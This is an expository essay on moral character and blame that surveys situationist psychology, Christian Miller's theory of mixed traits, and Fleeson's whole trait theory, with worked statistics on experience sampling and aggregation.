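# Mixed and variable character traits as grounds for moral agency and blame

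## The dispute over character and what it means for blame

Moral character is the part of a person's psychology that people describe with words such as honest, kind, cowardly or cruel. Philosophers have theorised about it since Plato, Aristotle and Confucius. In the Aristotelian tradition, good character is firm, so others can rely on a person who has it even when circumstances push her towards doing wrong. In the twentieth century, psychologists began to test whether people's character is this firm, and many of their results suggest it isn't. A child who behaves honestly in one test may cheat in the next. But the psychologist William Fleeson reported in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that people's average behaviour in one week closely matches their average behaviour in another.

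That combination has divided philosophers over what character is and whether most people have one. The dispute matters for blame because people who blame a wrongdoer commonly condemn her character as well as her action. If most characters are patchy, it is an open question whether a patchy character is enough to make someone the kind of being who can deserve blame.

### Traits and how far they reach

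Philosophers usually treat a trait as a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under the right conditions. Dry salt is soluble because it would dissolve in water, and a brave person is likewise brave even when nothing calls for courage. In *Character and Consistency*, the second chapter of *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris works out what this implies for evidence of traits. He first says that a person with a trait will act accordingly whenever a relevant situation arises, then weakens this to a probability "markedly above chance", since an honest person can tell one lie and still be honest. He concedes that the phrase is vague, but thinks some vagueness is unavoidable because traits require different degrees of consistency. A loyal person may need a nearly perfect record, whereas a compassionate person may need to help on only some of the occasions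 when she could.

Not all behaviour that fits a trait is good evidence of it. If everyone at a party is chatty, one guest's chatter is weak evidence that she is talkative by nature. Similarly, a closely supervised exam is a poor test of honesty. Doris therefore gives most weight to behaviour in what he calls diagnostic situations, which discourage the behaviour enough that, when someone does it anyway, her own dispositions explain it better than her surroundings do. Character traits also involve motives. An honest person tells the truth at least partly because she values truthfulness, so someone who returns lost wallets only because she fears being caught on camera lacks honesty in this fuller sense, however consistently she returns them.

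A global trait shows itself across many kinds of situation relevant to it, while a local trait covers only one narrow kind. A student who will not copy in an exam, pad an expenses claim or lie to a friend has global honesty. Her classmate, who never copies in exams but pads his expenses and lies to his friends, has only the local trait of honesty in exams.

Behaviour is stable over time when it is similar each time the same kind of situation recurs, and cross-situationally consistent when it is similar across different kinds of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates both with temperance. A woman who eats moderately every time she goes to a restaurant shows stability. To be consistent, she must also be moderate at home, in airports, with friends and alone, and in drinking and sex. She could easily be stable without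 being consistent if she ordered a salad at every restaurant and gorged every night at home. Doris defines a global trait as requiring both stability and consistency, whereas a local trait requires only stability within its own narrow range.

### The situationist challenge

Situationism is the view that situations explain behaviour better than global traits do. It became prominent in psychology in 1968, when Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that psychologists had not found the consistency that global traits imply. Many psychologists had moved away from it by the 1980s. Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris revived its findings to argue against Aristotelian virtue ethics, a family of moral theories centred on lasting excellences of character.

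The philosopher Christian Miller has reconstructed their argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his version. If most people had the traditional virtues and vices as global traits, suitable experiments would show most people behaving in a certain way. Suitable experiments do not show this. So most people do not have such traits. The argument is valid, and critics have mostly questioned its premises, asking whether the experiments test for virtue and whether a virtuous person would have acted as the argument assumes.

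Skeptics about character claim less than some of their slogans suggest. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, wrote that "people typically lack character", but he introduced the phrase as a crude way of putting things. His claim is about what is typical, and he has allowed that a few people may be thoroughly virtuous or thoroughly vicious. Harman at first went further, suggesting in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character, but he was more guarded ten years later. Harman (2009), in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, denied that social psychology proves the absence of character traits, and held that it undermines people's confidence that such traits obviously exist. He suspects that their existence looks obvious only because observers habitually attribute actions to the agent's character and overlook subtle features of the situation as the agent saw it. Psychologists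 call this habit the fundamental attribution error. Some of them doubt that anyone has defined the error precisely, but Harman notes that even they agree that observers often infer traits from thin evidence.

Many defenders of Aristotle reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so its absence in most people is no surprise. Aristotle did think that most people obey fear more than shame. This reply may well work as a defence of the moral theory, but it leaves open what sort of character the non-virtuous majority has, and most people who are blamed belong to that majority.

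### What the schoolchildren did

Harman and Doris concentrated on experiments about helping, but some of the oldest evidence in the dispute concerns honesty. In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published a very large study of honest and deceptive behaviour in schoolchildren, which *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* lists among the four studies on which the philosophical challenge has largely rested. According to *Character and Consistency*, they found that the children behaved inconsistently even across quite similar situations. They concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

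Mischel included this work in his review forty years later. Fleeson reports that, across the studies Mischel reviewed, people's behaviour in one situation correlated with their behaviour in a different one at no more than about .3 to .4. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here it measures how far people keep their places relative to one another when the situation changes. A child's standing in one test would exactly predict her standing in another if the correlation were 1, and would not help predict it if the correlation were 0.

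Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for, so a correlation of .3 accounts for 9 per cent of the variation and one of .4 for 16 per cent. If two children are picked at random and scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the child who was more honest in the first test will also be more honest in the second about 60 times in 100 when the correlation is .3, and about 63 times when it is .4, compared with 50 times by chance.

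The correlation does not depend on the general level of behaviour. Every child might cheat more in one test than in the other, and the correlation could still be perfect if the children kept the same rank order. Fleeson gives the example of an extravert who may talk less in a seminar than at a party but still talk more than the other people in the seminar. When correlations are no higher than .3 or .4, people keep their rank only to a limited degree, and the most talkative guests at the party are probably not the most talkative members of the seminar.

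The correlation is much lower than it would be if honest children were honest more or less everywhere. But Hartshorne and May's own conclusion goes beyond what a low correlation can support. The situation does not account for all the variation that one test leaves unexplained in another. Some of it is chance on the day, and some may reflect lasting differences in how particular children respond to particular kinds of temptation, as when one boy always copies answers but never steals and his friend does the reverse. A correlation between two different situations cannot separate these possibilities, so researchers have to put the same child in the same kind of situation again and see whether she does the same thing.

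### What the situationists left standing

Doris rejects the consistency of global traits across different situations, but he accepts a version of their stability, expecting that a person will often act the same way when similar situations recur. He therefore explicitly accepts local traits. Harman "seems to be amenable" to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neither holds that people are interchangeable or that a situation determines what everyone in it will do.

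The local traits Doris has in mind can be very narrow. He imagines a shopper who reliably helps a stranger pick up dropped papers when she has just found a coin in a phone booth, and reliably walks on when she has not. (The experiment behind the example had replication problems, so the example is better as an illustration of how narrow a trait could be than as evidence that anyone has it.) On this view, a personality is a loose collection of many such traits, some good and some bad, and the same person can be disposed to honesty in some situations and dishonesty in others. Doris calls such a personality fragmented. He explains that friends and colleagues seem much more consistent because most people encounter a fairly regular set of situations, and even people who know each other well see each other in only some of them.

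Fragmentation is one of several accounts of ordinary character. Some philosophers think that most people have global traits and that these are vices. Miller argues that most people have mixed traits, which are global but too good to be vices and too bad to be virtues. Fleeson starts from measurement and treats personality as a distribution of behaviours around a stable centre, an idea that he and Eranda Jayawickreme developed into whole trait theory. Miller and Fleeson both accept that behaviour varies a great deal, but they still think people have lasting traits.

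### Blaming an act and judging a character

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly in a way that makes it a fitting target of praise or blame. Ordinary adults are the standard case. A storm that wrecks a house is not a moral agent, and neither is a baby who tears an earring out of someone's ear. To blame someone is to judge that she did wrong and to hold it against her, typically with resentment, reproach or a demand that she explain herself. The test of moral agency is whether blame would be fitting, not whether anyone feels it, since people sometimes rage at the weather.

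Blaming someone for an act is different from judging their character. Suppose an accountant hides a loss from her client. To blame her for hiding it, the client needs to know what she did, what she knew and whether anyone forced her. If he also calls her a dishonest person, he is making a much larger claim about how she tends to behave and how she would behave in situations he has never seen. One concealed loss is poor evidence for that claim. The situationist findings bear most directly on this larger claim because it relies on the consistency across situations that Hartshorne and May failed to find.

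Harman finds more reason to believe in virtuous and vicious acts than in virtuous and vicious people, and he would keep judgements of acts but largely give up judgements of character. He suggests it may be enough to say that the citizens of Nazi Germany who took part in the persecution of the Jews acted badly, without concluding anything about their characters or about what people in other countries would have done in their place. On this view, we could still condemn an act even if the strongest form of situationism were true. But Harman assumes that the people in his examples are moral agents, so he does not explain what makes the person who acted a fit target of blame.

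### Compatible, necessary or sufficient

Whether an inconsistent character can support blame is really several questions. Let an inconsistent character be one whose traits show themselves unevenly from one kind of situation to another, though in patterns that last over time. Its relation to moral agency could then be any of the following:

- Compatible: a being can have an inconsistent character and be a moral agent.
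- Necessary: every moral agent has an inconsistent character.
- Sufficient: every being with an inconsistent character is a moral agent.

The claim that people with inconsistent characters can be moral agents is easy to defend. Ordinary adults are the standard example of moral agents, and they have inconsistent characters if the evidence about most people is even roughly right. A philosopher who denied the claim would have to limit agency to people with thoroughgoing virtues or vices, which would excuse nearly everyone from nearly all blame.

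An inconsistent character does not seem necessary for moral agency. The few thoroughly virtuous people whose existence Doris allows would have consistent characters, yet they would deserve praise for what they do, which makes them moral agents. The weaker claim that every moral agent has a lasting character of some kind, consistent or not, is also open to dispute. Jean-Paul Sartre, whose view Harman discusses with some sympathy, denied that people have fixed characters at all, because he thought they remain free to act differently whatever they have done before.

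The claim that having such a character is sufficient for moral agency is the hardest of these claims to defend. Showing that the two are compatible does not support it, since having a pulse is also compatible with moral agency but does not make anyone a moral agent. The claim also covers every being with such a character, so evidence about human adults cannot establish it, because human adults also understand what they are doing, can see reasons against it, and can often stop. Testing the claim requires beings that have the pattern of behaviour but may lack these abilities. A dog may be gentle with the family and savage near its food bowl, week after week, and hardly anyone thinks it deserves blame for the savagery. Chatbots are a newer case, since their behaviour also varies around patterns that researchers can measure. A defender of sufficiency can answer that the dog's habits are not a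 character in the relevant sense, because the dog does not value anything in the way an honest person values the truth. But then the valuing may be what makes a being a moral agent, and the defender still has to show that the uneven, lasting pattern of behaviour contributes anything to that.

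## Miller's theory of mixed traits

Doris breaks character up into many local traits. Miller instead attributes much of the same uneven behaviour to mixed traits, which he thinks partly explain when people help, cheat, lie and hurt one another. He presented this theory in *Moral Character: An Empirical Theory* (2013) and compared it with its rivals in *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014).

### What a mixed trait is

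Miller defines a character trait as a cluster of dispositions to form, or not to form, certain beliefs and desires. In *Academic Research*, an annotated list of his publications, he gives the example of a cruel person, who is disposed to want to hurt others. A mixed trait contains both morally good and morally bad dispositions. Nielsen's 2014 review of *Character and Moral Psychology* quotes Miller's explanation that these traits have "significant morally positive aspects", so they are not vices, and "significant morally negative aspects", so they are not virtues.

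The trait is nothing over and above the cluster. Miller (2010), in *Character Traits, Social Psychology and Impediments to Helping Behavior*, was still calling his proposed traits "global helping traits", but he already insisted that they are "not mysterious entities". The relevant mental states constitute the trait, and do not merely accompany it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a trait of this kind can cause behaviour because the dispositions in it can. If a woman's mixed helping trait explains why she helped someone, it does so because particular beliefs and desires of hers led her to help. (Whether traits really do reduce to smaller dispositions in this way is a further dispute.)

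Miller (2015), in *Aristotle, Contemporary Psychology, and the Space between Virtue and Vice*, treats virtue and vice as categories with thresholds. A person has to meet certain standards before she counts as compassionate at all, and only then does it make sense to ask how compassionate she is. His standards for compassion include these:

- She typically tries to help when the need is obvious and helping takes very little effort.
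- She would not help much less often if she stopped feeling guilty, embarrassed or cheerful.
- She helps mainly for morally admirable reasons.

Similarly, an honest person regularly refrains from cheating when the rules are fair and she has freely agreed to take part, even if cheating would certainly benefit her. Miller thinks most people fall short of these standards. But he thinks they are too good to count as callous, since a callous person would lack strong desires to help out of concern for others or a sense of duty.

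In Miller's theory, a mixed trait is a single trait with good and bad elements. It can be closer to virtue or to vice depending on how strong those elements are, and it can improve until it becomes a virtue. Personality questionnaires, by contrast, often score everyone on every trait, so one person could score 2 out of 9 for generosity and 8 out of 9 for stinginess. Miller rejects this approach for moral traits because he thinks nobody can have a virtue and its opposing vice at the same time.

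Aristotelians have labels for people who are neither virtuous nor vicious. A continent person has bad desires but masters them, while an incontinent person knows what she should do but gives in to temptation. Miller objects that people don't stay in one of these categories, even within one area of life. The same man may help a neighbour gladly on Monday, help her reluctantly on Tuesday and pretend not to see her on Wednesday. Aristotle also described "the Many", who have the wrong values but can still improve. Miller finds this description too bleak, because the experiments suggest that ordinary people already have some good desires.

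*In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* argues that the evidence for Miller's theory does not reflect the standards most people would use to judge someone virtuous or vicious. In many of the helping experiments, strangers need small favours. A nurse who is devoted to her patients might walk past a stranger's dropped papers, and plenty of people would still call her compassionate. If those people are right, mixed traits are less common than Miller believes, though his account of how they work could still be correct.

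### From a broken camera to a helpful act

Miller's account of helping draws on a field experiment that Regan, Williams and Sparling published in 1972. In a shopping centre, a man asked women to take his photograph and led some of them to believe that they had broken his camera. A few minutes later, each woman had a chance to tell a shopper that her bag was leaking candy. Of the women who thought they had broken the camera, 55 per cent told the shopper. Of those who had no such reason to feel guilty, only 15 per cent did. (Miller's 2010 paper gives 16 per cent.)

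On Miller's reading, most of the guilty women who helped did so to relieve their guilt. His theory would explain such a woman's behaviour roughly as follows:

1. **Situation:** She sees a shopper whose bag is leaking candy.
2. **What is salient to her:** She still feels guilty about the camera and wants the feeling to stop, so the leaking bag matters to her as a chance to do some good.
3. **Belief:** She believes that telling the shopper would ease her guilt, and would do so better than anything else she could do at that moment.
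4. **Desire:** She is disposed to want to help whenever helping would relieve her guilt in this way, so she now wants to tell the shopper.
5. **Act:** She tells the shopper about the bag.

She need not think any of this through consciously. The same trait can also keep her from helping. Miller thinks people are disposed to want not to help when helping would prolong their guilt or when something else would relieve it better. For example, if she could easily find the man and pay for his camera, she might ignore the candy.

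Miller calls a factor such as guilt an enhancer when it makes helping more likely, and an inhibitor when it makes helping less likely. His 2010 paper places guilt outside the mixed helping trait, as something that triggers it. He also places the desire to get rid of guilt outside the trait, because that desire has no direct connection to helping and a person could satisfy it in other ways. The trait includes the disposition to want to help when helping would relieve guilt, along with beliefs about which helpful acts would relieve it. His 2015 paper describes the trait's contents in the same way. So enhancers and inhibitors act on the trait from outside, but the trait includes a person's sensitivity to them. Doris and Spino, in their review of *Character and Moral Psychology*, instead describe relieving guilt by helping others as a component of the trait. Miller accepts that others may prefer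 to draw the boundary elsewhere, and says the real issue is whether the mental states exist.

### How far the guilt finding can be trusted

Many other experimenters in the 1960s and 1970s made people believe they had done harm and then watched whether they helped. According to *Emotion and prosocial behavior* (2017), some participants thought they had given another participant an electric shock, toppled a table that held someone's thesis data or injured a six-week-old lab rat. Miller says in an abstract for a paper on guilt that researchers have typically found a robust positive correlation between guilt and helping. This evidence supports the general finding better than one experiment in a shopping centre could. But these experiments were variations on the camera study, so they do not show that a gap as large as 40 percentage points is typical.

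The evidence that guilt was the cause is weaker. Early experimenters often assumed their participants felt guilty and did not measure it. People may also help after an accident because they want to look good. *Interpersonal Determinants Of Helping And The Transgression-compliance Relationship* describes an experiment in which 63 people saw someone spill a box of computer cards and then had a chance to volunteer for an unrelated study. They were more willing to volunteer when they had to answer publicly than when they could answer anonymously. A wish to look good could also be part of a mixed trait, but it is not the part Miller uses to explain the camera study.

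The camera study is also weaker evidence about individuals than about groups. If the two groups of women were otherwise alike, guilt changed what at least 40 in every 100 women did. Yet 45 in 100 of the women who believed they had just broken a stranger's camera said nothing to the shopper. They may have lacked the disposition to relieve guilt by helping, or they may have had it but something else outweighed it. The experimenters tested each woman only once, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

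### Empathy, bystanders and bad moods

Miller thinks people sometimes help for another person's sake, not only to make themselves feel better. He cites an experiment in which Toi and Batson played psychology students an interview with Carol Marcy, a fictional classmate who had broken both legs in a car accident. They asked half the students to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Carol felt. Later, 33 per cent of the objective listeners agreed to help her catch up on lectures, compared with 71 per cent of those who had imagined her feelings. Carol had explained that she would be studying at home, so students who refused would not have to face her in class. Miller takes this as good evidence that the students who empathised helped mainly for her sake. The disposition to respond this way is one of the good parts of the mixed helping trait.

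Fear of embarrassment can keep people from helping. In a 1969 experiment by Latané and Rodin, participants heard someone in the next room cry out in terrible pain. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent helped, but only 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did not react did so. Miller thinks the participants with a stranger held back at least partly because they were afraid of embarrassing themselves.

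Bad moods can increase or reduce helping. In 1978 Weyant put some people in a bad mood by telling them they had done poorly on an anagram test, then gave them a chance to volunteer for a charity. When volunteering offered the helper large benefits and imposed a small burden, 71 per cent of the people in a bad mood volunteered, compared with 33 per cent of the others. When it offered small benefits and imposed a large burden, 5 per cent of those in a bad mood volunteered, compared with 29 per cent of the others. When the benefits and burden were both large or both small, mood made little or no difference.

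Miller explains this pattern with the mood management hypothesis, which holds that people in a bad mood look for ways to feel better and help others when helping seems a good way to do so. Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini tested the idea in 1984 by asking some people to recall sad experiences, then giving everyone a placebo and telling half of them that it would freeze their mood. Among people who thought their mood could still change, 58 per cent of the sad participants volunteered to make phone calls for a blood charity, compared with 33 per cent of the others. Among those who thought their mood was frozen, 42 per cent volunteered whether they were sad or not. Some psychologists dispute the hypothesis, but it explains why the same mood can have opposite effects.

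On a simpler theory, everyone has a plain desire to help people in need, which some moods strengthen and others weaken. Miller considers this viable but doubts that many people have such a desire to any significant degree. In a 1972 study by Konečni, for example, only 15 per cent of people in the comparison group stopped to help pick up dropped computer cards. If people had this desire, he would expect more of them to do something so easy. He adds that his helping traits were never meant to explain all helping, only why people help more or less often than they do when nothing in particular is prompting them.

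### Cheating

The mixed cheating trait has the same structure. According to Miller, most people believe that cheating is wrong and want to avoid being caught. They are also disposed to want to cheat when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, but they still want to think of themselves as honest and have others think so. Someone with this combination would cheat a little when she thinks she can get away with it, but stop before she has to admit to herself that she is a cheat.

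Miller illustrates this with an experiment that Nina Mazar and colleagues published in 2008. Participants tried to solve 20 problems after writing down either ten books they had read at school or as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember. When an experimenter checked their work, they solved 3.1 problems on average, whichever list they had written. When they could recycle their worksheets and report any score they liked, those who had listed books claimed an average of 4.2 problems, while those who had recalled the commandments claimed 2.8. Miller concludes that a moral reminder can prevent or outweigh the desire to cheat.

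That conclusion now needs better support, because when Bruno Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment across many laboratories in 2018, they did not find that recalling the commandments reduced cheating. Their result casts doubt on one proposed inhibitor of cheating, but it leaves open whether people are torn between gaining something and keeping a good opinion of themselves, which matters more for Miller's theory.

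Miller says his reviews of research on helping, harming, cheating, lying, stealing and sharing goods all point to mixed traits. He limits the claim to contemporary adults in the West because they were the participants in the vast majority of the studies. He sounds less confident in the abstract of a 2015 chapter that applies the theory to theft and the distribution of resources, where he calls the results "a mixed bag".

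### How inconsistent behaviour can be consistent

Miller calls a mixed helping trait global, even though a person who has it may help only occasionally, because the same cluster of dispositions operates in many kinds of situation. People can feel guilty about a broken camera, a forgotten birthday or a lie, for example, and can try to relieve the guilt by warning a shopper, visiting a relative or giving to charity. The trait also operates repeatedly in the same kind of situation. It therefore has the cross-situational consistency and the stability that Doris requires of a global trait, provided the situations are classified correctly.

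The classification depends on a distinction between nominal and psychological features of situations, which Walter Mischel and his colleagues developed after his 1968 book. Nominal features are those an observer would use to describe a situation, such as the place, the time or the activity. Psychological features are those that matter to the person in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who feels criticised both at the bowling alley and at the office, and reacts defensively in both. The two situations have very different nominal features but share a psychological one, the criticism the person perceives.

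Suppose Ben helps people only when he is in a good mood. Twice a colleague drops some papers, and twice a tourist asks him for directions. Ben is in a good mood the first time each happens and in a bad mood the second. An observer who classifies the occasions by their nominal features will find that Ben helps his colleague half the time and tourists half the time, which looks erratic. If she classifies them by his mood, she will find that he always helps when he is in a good mood and never helps when he is in a bad one. She could then predict whether he would agree to help a neighbour with a sofa, provided she knew his mood.

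Both classifications are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Ben's mood helps explain what he does. But the tourist who needs directions has no reason to care about Ben's mood, and helpfulness that depends on mood is no substitute for kindness. Miller agrees, since one of his standards for compassion is that a person's helpfulness should not depend on a good mood.

### Will the same conditions ever recur?

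Doris and Spino admire Miller's books but doubt that his traits can produce much consistency. Ben is an easy case because only his mood matters. A real person might be slightly guilty, rather embarrassed and very angry at once, with many beliefs about what is going on. If what he does depends on the whole mixture, and the mixture never recurs, his behaviour will be as tied to particular situations as the situationists said it was. Doris and Spino point out that even a good mood may have an unrepeatable cause, such as a philosopher getting tenure in her first job.

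Miller does not answer this objection directly in the works discussed here, but he could reply that the cause of a mood often matters less than the mood itself. In 1997 Robert Baron studied helping in shopping malls. Between 45 and 61 per cent of people who had just passed fragrant shops such as bakeries helped, compared with 12.5 to 25 per cent of people near shops such as clothing stores. Miller attributes the difference to the good mood the smell put people in. If good news and the smell of cookies both make people more helpful by cheering them up, good moods can form a repeatable type even though no two have exactly the same history.

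This reply works only if the factors combine in a fairly orderly way. With ten factors, each present or absent, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody could learn from experience what a person does in each of them. But if guilt usually makes someone more helpful and anger usually makes him less helpful, an observer could make a reasonable guess about a combination she had never seen. Weyant found a more complicated pattern, in which the effect of a bad mood depended on the burdens and benefits of helping, but one hypothesis could still explain it.

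Baron compared different groups of shoppers, so his results also do not show that any particular shopper is reliably more helpful whenever she is cheerful, and this reply cannot fill that gap. Filling it would require longitudinal studies, which observe the same people repeatedly, in different moods and places. Miller recognises the need for such studies and suggests that his standards for virtue could guide them. But he illustrates a mixed trait over a year with charts of an imaginary man called Larry.

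### Greg, who is honest every other time

Doris and Spino also worry that the kind of consistency Miller describes is too easy to find, because any series of acts is consistent by some standard. If a person does a, d, g, h, j, p, p, f and a, an observer can credit him with a disposition to do exactly those things in that order, but would learn almost nothing about him by doing so. Because a mixed trait can include so many dispositions, Doris and Spino suspect that Miller could always find one to fit whatever a person did, even when his friends would say he had acted out of character.

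They illustrate the problem with Greg, who has what they call interval honesty. Each honest act exhausts his moral resources, so he cannot act honestly at the next opportunity, and his record alternates perfectly between honest and dishonest acts. He is consistent relative to his psychological situation, since he is honest whenever he is rested and dishonest whenever he is exhausted. But nobody would call him honest, and his friends would be unwise to trust him.

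Anyone who has noticed Greg's pattern can predict that he will be dishonest next time, and she will be proved wrong if he is honest twice in a row. The disposition to produce the string of letters only describes what has already happened. Greg's case therefore shows that a person can be perfectly predictable and still be unreliable in the way that matters for honesty, but it does not show that psychological consistency is always empty. Miller can accept this, because he would not call Greg honest either. Doris and Spino agree that the point need not trouble him, since he is describing the traits people have, not defending the traditional virtues.

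The charge of emptiness is more serious. Doris and Spino report that Miller answered it briefly in a footnote to his 2013 book, where he suggested that a person could still be inconsistent if her conscious and unconscious states conflicted. They reply that a theorist could build the conflict into the trait, for instance as a disposition to act aggressively whenever she feels conscious deference and unconscious resentment. Their reply seems right, because if a theorist may add any disposition after the fact, he can add that one too.

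Miller has a better answer in his earlier work. In 2010 he made conditional predictions about people with a helping trait. For example, such a person will probably help when she is in a moderately good mood and the task is not too demanding, and probably will not help when nothing has triggered the trait. These predictions can fail. If someone is no more helpful when she is cheerful, and often helps strangers when nothing has triggered her trait, she does not have the trait that Miller described. Her behaviour counts against attributing the trait to her as long as he specified the dispositions before he saw what she did. If he says only that she has some mixed helping trait, he has predicted very little.

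### A list of causes under another name

Daniel Putman (2015) raises a more basic objection in a review of *Moral Character*. He praises Miller's survey of the experiments but asks what anyone gains by positing a trait in addition to the factors that affect helping. Psychologists have found that these factors include guilt, moods and even pleasant smells. Putman thinks that Miller turns this list of influences into a thing. Dogs bark more or less depending on their surroundings, their history and their physical condition, but a trainer would learn nothing from hearing that a dog has a "Mixed Barking Trait". Putman is also unimpressed by Miller's claim that his theory predicts mixed motives in new areas, since Miller built the theory from studies that had already found them.

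Miller had already answered part of this in 2010, when he denied that his traits were mysterious entities. If a trait is just a cluster of dispositions, he has not added anything to them. That answer does not show that the word "trait" is useful, but he could add that attributing a trait to someone gives different information from listing causes. The finding that guilt increases helping describes the average person in an experiment. We cannot learn from it whether a particular woman, Anna, tends to relieve her guilt by helping or by avoiding everyone for a week. Saying that Anna has a certain mixed helping trait means saying which of these she is disposed to do, and that she will probably still be disposed to do it next month. Similarly, it would help a dog trainer to know that a particular dog barks at men in hats and ignores the doorbell, even if she has no use for the label.

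Putman also says that mixed traits are purely descriptive and so offer little help to ethics. This is hard to reconcile with Miller's 2015 paper, which treats how to classify a person's helping as a moral question and allows that some mixed traits are better than others. Someone who usually helps out of empathy is closer to compassion than someone who helps only when he feels guilty, even if both help equally often. Putman could reply by comparing their motives without calling them traits. But if he grants that the motives belong to lasting dispositions that differ between people, he has accepted what Miller means by a mixed trait and objects only to the name.

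## Whole trait theory and traits as distributions of behaviour

Miller charted a year of helping by an imaginary person, Larry. Psychologists have asked many real people to keep shorter records of how they behave from hour to hour. Fleeson based his account of traits on such records, and in *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) developed it into a theory in which every trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's behaviour over many moments, and the explanatory part is the set of mental mechanisms that produce the behaviour. They worked out the theory for the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists often use to compare people: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (which some researchers call openness to experience).

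### Asking people what they are doing now

People describe what they are like in general on a standard personality questionnaire, whereas in experience sampling they report repeatedly on what they are like at the moment. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* explains that researchers take many short measures over a week, a fortnight or a month to observe people in a range of circumstances. In the version Fleeson describes, participants carry a small electronic device for a few weeks and rate, several times a day, how well each of the five traits describes their current behaviour on a scale from 1 to 7.

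Each rating records a state, which has the same content as a trait but is much shorter. Someone in an extraverted state is talkative, assertive and energetic at that moment. A shy man can be in a highly extraverted state for an hour at his sister's wedding without becoming an extravert.

Suppose Ruth, an invented participant, rates her extraversion five times a day for two weeks, which gives 70 ratings. She gives herself a 4 thirty times, a 3 and a 5 fifteen times each, a 2 and a 6 four times each, and a 1 and a 7 once each. This tally is her density distribution for extraversion. Its average is 4, but most of her ratings are above or below that.

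Someone who rated himself 4 on all 70 occasions would have the same average as Ruth, though the full record of ratings would distinguish them. Both might circle 4 on an ordinary questionnaire, and *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* warns that researchers could then treat two such people as equivalent even though their experiences differ.

Ruth's ratings depend on how well she judges herself. After a bad phone call she may feel flat and rate herself as quiet while her colleagues hear her talking as much as ever. Her ratings would then exaggerate how much her visible behaviour varies. Studies also differ in how long a "moment" is. According to *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, some researchers ask about the present, others about the last few minutes or hours, and others about the past day or week. A rating of a whole day is a rough average, so it can hide ups and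 downs that a rating of the last half-hour would show.

### Variable moments, steady weeks

In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001), Fleeson reported three experience-sampling studies of the Big Five that covered two to three weeks of everyday life. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait.

Fleeson measured this variation by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. The participants' behaviour varied just as much as their emotions did, even though most people think of happiness and distress as passing conditions. The standard deviation of the typical participant's own ratings was also larger than that of the participants' averages, so a typical person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour varied from person to person.

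Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* reports on a sample of 54 people. For each trait, the researchers calculated how much each person's ratings varied, averaged the results, and compared this figure with how much people's average ratings varied. The variation within people tended to be larger. In a set of studies that Fleeson published with Patrick Gallagher in 2009, participants rated their behaviour over the previous half-hour, and *How Stable, Really?* reports that variation within people again exceeded variation between them. But people's scores on trait questionnaires generally predicted how much of the corresponding behaviour they showed overall, so the questionnaires were measuring something that showed up in daily life.

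The ratings look very different when averaged. Fleeson divided each participant's record into weeks and compared the weekly averages. Each person's averages were almost identical from week to week but differed from other people's. Across participants, the averages from different periods typically correlated at around .9, which he describes as among the highest correlations in psychology.

Fleeson concludes that both sides were right in the old dispute over whether traits or situations explain behaviour. We can best predict how Ruth will act at three o'clock on Thursday from what she will be doing and whom she will be with, and how she will act on average next month from how she acted on average this month.

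### Why averaging works

Psychologists call this kind of averaging aggregation. It works because a person's ups and downs partly cancel out, and the effect is easy to calculate. Let X be one of Ruth's ratings, M her personal mean and d the amount by which she is above or below that mean at the moment:

X = M + d

If M is 4 and Ruth rates herself 6 at a party, d is +2. If she rates herself 3 in a meeting an hour later, d is −1. Her personal mean, M, stays the same while d changes from moment to moment.

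Now take a whole group of people. Let B be the standard deviation of their personal means and W the standard deviation of each person's momentary deviations, which for simplicity is the same for everyone. Squaring a standard deviation gives a variance, and when the deviations are unrelated to the means the two variances add up to the total. The share of the variance that lies between people is therefore:

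s = B² / (B² + W²)

This share is also the expected correlation between two ratings that the same people give at two randomly chosen moments. If s is 1, everyone always acts at her own level, while if s is 0, everyone has the same average, so nobody could tell people apart by watching them for longer.

Averaging k independent ratings leaves the differences between personal means as they were but divides the variance of the deviations by k. Putting W²/k in place of W² and rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of an average:

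R = k × s / (1 + (k − 1) × s)

Reliability here is the correlation to expect between two such averages for the same people, such as their averages for two different weeks.

For example, if B is 0.6 and W is 1.0 on the seven-point scale, then s is 0.36 / 1.36, or about 0.26. Roughly a quarter of the variance in single ratings is therefore between people, and the rest is within them. Five ratings a day give 35 in a week. If they are independent, the reliability of the weekly average is about 0.93.

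| Number of ratings averaged | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 5 (one day) | 0.64 |
| 35 (one week) | 0.93 |
| 70 (two weeks) | 0.96 |

With these numbers, two of Ruth's ratings would differ by a little over a point on average, while two of her weekly averages would differ by only about a fifth of a point. A fairly introverted man might have a mean of 3.4 and a fairly extraverted woman a mean of 4.6. If their ratings follow bell-shaped curves, he will be more extraverted than she is in about 20% of randomly chosen pairs of moments, but his weekly average will almost never be higher than hers.

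The illustration is realistic for many studies. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that in earlier research the share of variance between people ranged from .18 to .33 across the Big Five. For an average of 35 ratings, the formula then gives reliabilities of about .88 to .95, the range in which Fleeson's weekly correlations fall. The share would have to exceed .5 for people to differ more from one another than from themselves.

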